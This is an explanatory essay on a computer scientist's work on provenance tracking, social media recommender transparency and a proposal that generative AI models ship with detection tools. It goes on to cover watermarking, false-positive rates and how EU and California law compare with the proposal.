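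Provenance records grow quickly. In the 2018 tests, compiling Linux took about seven minutes and produced just over 25 million edges, or roughly 60,000 a second. To save space, CamFlow's users can record only chosen programs, people or types of event. When the team left out directories and permission checks, the record of fetching one web page shrank by 20%, from 12.45 to 9.98 kilobytes. Following only a few applications can save far more, but the organisation has to know beforehand what an auditor will ask. It needs every flow into a table to establish where the table came from, but every flow out of a patient's file to establish where her data went, so a record trimmed for one of these purposes may be useless for the other.

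Even a complete graph shows only that the anonymising program ran, not that it removed the names. The graph also stops at the last machine that runs CamFlow. If the university's computers don't run it, the registry's record ends with the packet it sent and the address it sent it to. The registry could show when it sent the data and which files the data came from, but would have to rely on the university's own records to find out whether anyone there had copied the data or deleted it on time.

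## From accountable systems to AI governance with Alistair Knott

From 29 April to 4 May 2018, the year of his British sabbatical, Eyers helped run "Towards Accountable Systems", a seminar on who should answer for a system when several organisations each run part of it. It took place at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for small research meetings in computer science. In *Towards Accountable Systems*, Eyers, Millard and colleagues (2018) wrote that the law's aims often did not match what the technology could do. They wanted lawyers and programmers to learn more about each other's work. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which began to apply three weeks after the seminar, gave them a pressing example.

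One working group discussed a home security camera that opens the door when it recognises a face. The group listed fourteen kinds of people and institutions that might be accountable for it, from designers and installers to regulators and courts, and concluded that no single remedy would be enough. Eyers's group discussed trust, using the example of a voice-controlled robot vacuum cleaner. Its members wanted a clear off switch for the microphone and a button that would make the robot explain what it had just done.

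A third group, which included Thomas Pasquier and Ken Moody, considered a sensor system that should alert carers when an elderly person stays in bed too long. If no alert arrives, a provenance record can show whether the mattress sensor failed or the software made the wrong decision. But the record depends on how much each company is willing to disclose, a problem that recurred in Eyers's later work on social media.

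Otago was setting up its Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy (CAIPP) at the same time. The New Zealand government announced a formal relationship with the centre on 2 May, midway through the seminar. The University of Otago lists computer scientists, philosophers, lawyers and a social work researcher on the steering committee. Eyers joined the committee, as did Alistair (Ali) Knott, then a colleague in Otago's computer science department. Knott had studied psychology and philosophy before taking a doctorate in AI.

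In 2020 Knott became one of New Zealand's representatives on the responsible AI working group of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). He and Dino Pedreschi of the University of Pisa led GPAI's project on social media governance, which began the same year, and Eyers took part as an invited specialist. By late 2022 Knott had moved to Victoria University of Wellington.

### Studying recommender algorithms

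A recommender algorithm chooses which posts a social media user sees and in what order. It learns from what the user clicks, likes or shares, but the user can only respond to posts the algorithm has already chosen. In *Responsible AI for Social Media Governance*, Knott, Hannah and colleagues (2021) were concerned that this loop could lead people towards narrower and more harmful material. Theoretical models showed that this could happen, but studies of real platforms had conflicting results on whether it did.

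In *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms*, Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2022) put much of the disagreement down to the limits of the methods available to outsiders. YouTube's public data service reported what the site would recommend to an anonymous viewer with no history, although real recommendations depend on history. Some researchers used bots that followed recommended links, but real people don't browse like that. Others asked volunteers to share their browsing records, and people drifting towards extremism may be less likely to volunteer.

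Social media companies have a better method, the A/B test. They divide users into groups at random, give each group a different version of the algorithm and compare how the groups behave. Other influences, such as political campaigners looking for followers, affect all the groups alike, so a consistent difference between groups must come from the algorithm. Users in different groups can talk to each other, but the authors considered this a minor problem by comparison.

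Twitter had shown that a company could publish such a result. When it introduced a personalised feed in 2016, it kept some users on a reverse chronological feed. Twitter's study compared over 11 million of these users with 46 million who had the personalised feed. According to Knott and colleagues, the algorithm increased the political content people saw in every category and country the study examined.

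The 2021 report proposed that a government and a company run a "fact-finding exercise" together. The company would add measures of users' attitudes to terrorist and violent extremist content to its existing experiments. It would disclose the algorithm's effects, but not its design or anyone's personal data. New Zealand was the test case, and its government invited one company to take part. The authors also wanted the communities that suffer most from online hate to have the strongest voice in defining harmful content.

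A year later, a plan for a pilot came out of the Christchurch Call, an agreement between governments and technology companies that followed the 2019 attacks on two Christchurch mosques. New Zealand and the United States would work with Twitter, Microsoft and OpenMined, which develops software for analysing data without exposing personal details. News of Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter broke just as the 2022 report was going to press. The authors recommended that companies send engineers to such discussions, not only lawyers and policy staff, and that an independent regulator coordinate further pilots.

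Eyers's web page still describes a study of this kind as something "we hope to be able to" carry out. A later paper from the project, *How the DSA can enable a public science* (2025), argued that outside researchers working under the EU's Digital Services Act need access to platforms' A/B tests, because the summary data that companies provide is far from adequate.

### A detector as a condition of release

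In 2023 the group took up a different problem, the AI models that were beginning to write the posts. Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2023) published a first version of their proposal, *State-of-the-art Foundation AI Models Should be Accompanied by Detection Mechanisms*, through GPAI in July. Their precedent was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages during 2019 while researchers tested whether people and software could recognise its output. People did badly. Software was right about 95% of the time on texts of around 200 words, but as little as 74% of the time when somebody had adapted the model to a particular subject. OpenAI did not repeat the staged release for its later models, and Knott and his colleagues wanted a formal version of this process to be compulsory.

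A revised version, *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2023), appeared in a journal that October. Eyers was the seventh of its twelve authors, who also included the prominent AI researchers Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio.

The proposal applies to any organisation that develops a foundation model for public use, whereas the July version had covered only state-of-the-art models. Before releasing the model, the organisation must demonstrate a reliable tool for detecting its output, and after release it must let the public use the tool for free. The rule does not cover simple spelling checkers or models that a company uses only internally. A small firm that builds a homework helper on another developer's model is also exempt, because that developer's detector should still work on the helper's output. The authors left open whether the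 rule should apply to models already in use.

They argued that readers sometimes need to know whether a person or an AI wrote something, whatever its quality. A teacher reading an essay, for example, can't judge how much the student has learned without knowing who wrote it. Laws that require people to label AI content help only when those people obey, and anyone can copy a chatbot's answer into an email without the label.

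A user would upload a text or an image and get back a probability that the model had produced it, with a margin of uncertainty. For a longer text, the tool might mark the passages most likely to come from the model. It could return no estimate if the text was very short. Since users don't know in advance which model to check for, a further tool would have to query the detectors for all the popular models and combine their results.

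### Three ways to build one

The authors described three methods but did not want the law to name any of them, because better ones might come along.

A **watermark** is a hidden pattern that the model adds as it produces content. In one well-known design for text, the software uses the preceding word to divide the vocabulary into two halves, "green" and "red", and makes the model slightly favour green words. Readers notice nothing. The detector repeats the division at each word and counts the greens. In 200 words by a human author, about 100 should be green by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7. If the detector counts 130, the excess is

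(130 − 100) / √(200 × ½ × ½) ≈ 4.2

standard deviations, which would happen by chance less than once in 50,000 texts. In a 20-word message with the same proportion of greens, the excess is only 1.3 standard deviations, which proves very little.

Another method relies on **statistical features** already in the content. For example, a language model tends to produce wording to which it assigns a high probability, so small changes to its text usually lower that probability. Small changes to human text have a less consistent effect. This method needs no hidden mark, but the authors expected such differences to shrink as models improved. They therefore argued that reliable detection would need the developer's help and should be the developer's responsibility.

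The authors thought the remaining option, a **private log**, deserved more attention. The company stores everything its model generates, and the detector searches the store for a close match, as a plagiarism checker does. Large AI companies already have the search technology. Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *AI content detection in the emerging information ecosystem*, pointed out another advantage. The company can see the user's instructions, so it can leave a letter out of the log if the user wrote it herself and only asked the model to tidy it up.

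But such a log would hold a lot of sensitive material, including letters about people's health, and the 2023 paper does not discuss how long companies should keep it. The log also can't include output from models that people run on their own computers, since the developer never sees it.

### Objections and replies

Detectors can mistake human content for AI content and AI content for human content. In response, the authors argued that regulators should decide which error rates are acceptable when they interpret the law, and that developers should test detectors on human and AI content not used to build them. In 2024 they added that the priority should be to avoid falsely accusing human authors, and that regulators should check whether some groups face more false accusations than others.

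The false-positive rate has to be very low. Suppose students submit 1,000 essays, of which AI wrote 100. A detector that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will flag 95 AI essays and 45 human ones, so about a third of the accusations are false. Combining detectors can make this worse. If ten detectors each wrongly flag 1% of human texts, and their mistakes are unrelated, a tool that flags any text that at least one of them flags will wrongly flag almost 10% of human texts.

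Recent evidence suggests that detectors built without an AI developer's help are more accurate than the authors expected. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), the economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas tested three commercial detectors and one open-source detector on many kinds of text written by people and by several AI models. The best detector, Pangram, almost never mistook human text for AI text or the reverse, and the open-source one did worst. This weakens the argument that only developers can make detection work, although a 2025 test can't show how well Pangram does on the models of late 2026.

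People will also try to evade any detector, so the authors argued that the law should require one that is reliable "in the current adversarial context". Developers would have to keep the detector up to date.

To address the cost of detectors, they suggested that companies could earn advertising revenue from a free detector, small firms could build on open-source tools, and governments could pay for research. They also considered the burden of having no detector, such as the hours teachers spend checking essays. Developers also have a reason to want detectors, because a model that trains indiscriminately on AI output tends to get worse.

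But self-interest may not be enough. The 2024 paper cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had an internal detector for ChatGPT's text that was 99.9% effective on long enough passages, but had debated for two years whether to release it. In a survey, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use the product less if it had reliable detection and a rival did not. This is a good argument for a rule that binds every company.

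Open-source models are the hardest case, because anyone with a copy can remove the code that supports detection. In 2023 the authors argued that most such models derive from a few well-known ones, whose licences could require later developers to keep the code. Developers could also make the code difficult to remove, and regulators would notice any model that attracted many users. They relied on ordinary policing to deal with criminals and hostile states. By 2024 they were recommending that regulation stop developers from openly releasing new "frontier" models, the most capable ones. That restriction is much broader than the detector rule and would also affect researchers and businesses that never publish the models' text.

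### Duties for media and technology companies

The 2024 paper, on which Eyers was fifth of seventeen authors, addressed who should have to use reliable detectors once they exist. Eyers and his co-authors expected schools and most employers to adopt them without a law, but were less confident that companies distributing content to large audiences would.

They wanted newspapers and broadcasters to check everything they publish and to label AI content clearly, even when an editor has reviewed it. They also wanted social media companies to have a legal duty to check all posts. The companies would normally leave AI content up with a label, but show it to fewer people if an account was posting large amounts to earn advertising revenue. Where one person or group ran many accounts to push the same AI-generated message, the company would remove them all. Users could choose not to receive AI content,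 and the company would regularly report how much it had found.

Search engines would exclude websites that carry a lot of undisclosed AI content. Media companies would have to tell their audiences whenever reliable detection was unavailable, since people might otherwise take a missing label as a sign of human authorship.

The authors recognised that moderation can restrict free expression. They argued that somebody who posts a text that an AI system wrote from scratch distributes it without expressing it, so the right to free expression may apply less strongly. They accepted that the poster's rights grow with her part in producing the text. Their argument is debatable, because people also express themselves by choosing what to pass on.

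They also supported standards that record where a photograph or recording came from and how people have edited it. A camera could attach the time and place, and a broadcaster could preserve them. They saw these standards as an addition to detectors, since copying a file can remove the information.

### The law by December 2026

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form and make them detectable as artificial. The methods must be reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", taking cost into account. The duty was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market more time.

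A voluntary code of practice adds detail to Article 50. Its first draft, from December 2025, asked companies that sign it to offer a free interface or public detector for checking whether content came from their systems. This is close to what the authors wanted, but a company can comply with Article 50 without signing the code.

California's AI Transparency Act requires companies to offer a free public detector for generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. The state passed it in 2024 and later delayed its start from January to August 2026. The act doesn't cover text, so it doesn't help a teacher who suspects that a student used AI to write an essay. A company that offers no detector risks a fine, but the detector doesn't need approval before the model is released.

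| | 2023 proposal | EU, Article 50(2) | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers text | Yes | Yes | No |
| Free public detector | Required | Not required | Required |
| Proof of a working detector before release | Required | Not required | Not required |

In the Science Media Centre's *AI experts call for more regulation*, Knott said the project had had "significant impacts" on both the EU's AI Act and its Digital Services Act. The 2024 paper described the detector proposal, "along with some allied efforts", as influential in the EU and the United States. The claim about the United States concerned an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

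The evidence for influence on the AI Act is suggestive. The final text mentions logging, which the group had promoted when few others did, among the possible methods. According to the 2023 journal paper, amendments by the European Parliament also referred to the proposal. But the Parliament adopted those amendments on 14 June 2023, before GPAI published the July report, which quotes them. An earlier draft may have reached the Parliament, but the published version can't have influenced that vote.

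### RAISE

Eyers and Knott are also both on the founding team of RAISE (Responsible Artificial Intelligence for a Smart Economy), a proposed New Zealand research programme led by Andrew Lensen of Victoria University of Wellington. RAISE's *Our Team* lists academics from six universities and several industry partners, with Eyers under "Trustworthy Systems & Industry" and Knott under "Trustworthy Frameworks", which covers ethics, law and regulation. RAISE's leaders were behind an open letter, which Knott signed, asking Parliament to regulate AI according to risk and to set up a national oversight body.

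In April 2026 the RAISE website still described its governing boards as proposed. The government has been planning a separate national AI research platform, with up to $70 million over seven years. MBIE's *Concepts selected for AI Research Platform* (2025) lists five concepts chosen for further development from more than 100 entries. RAISE is not one of them, and it is unclear whether the team entered.
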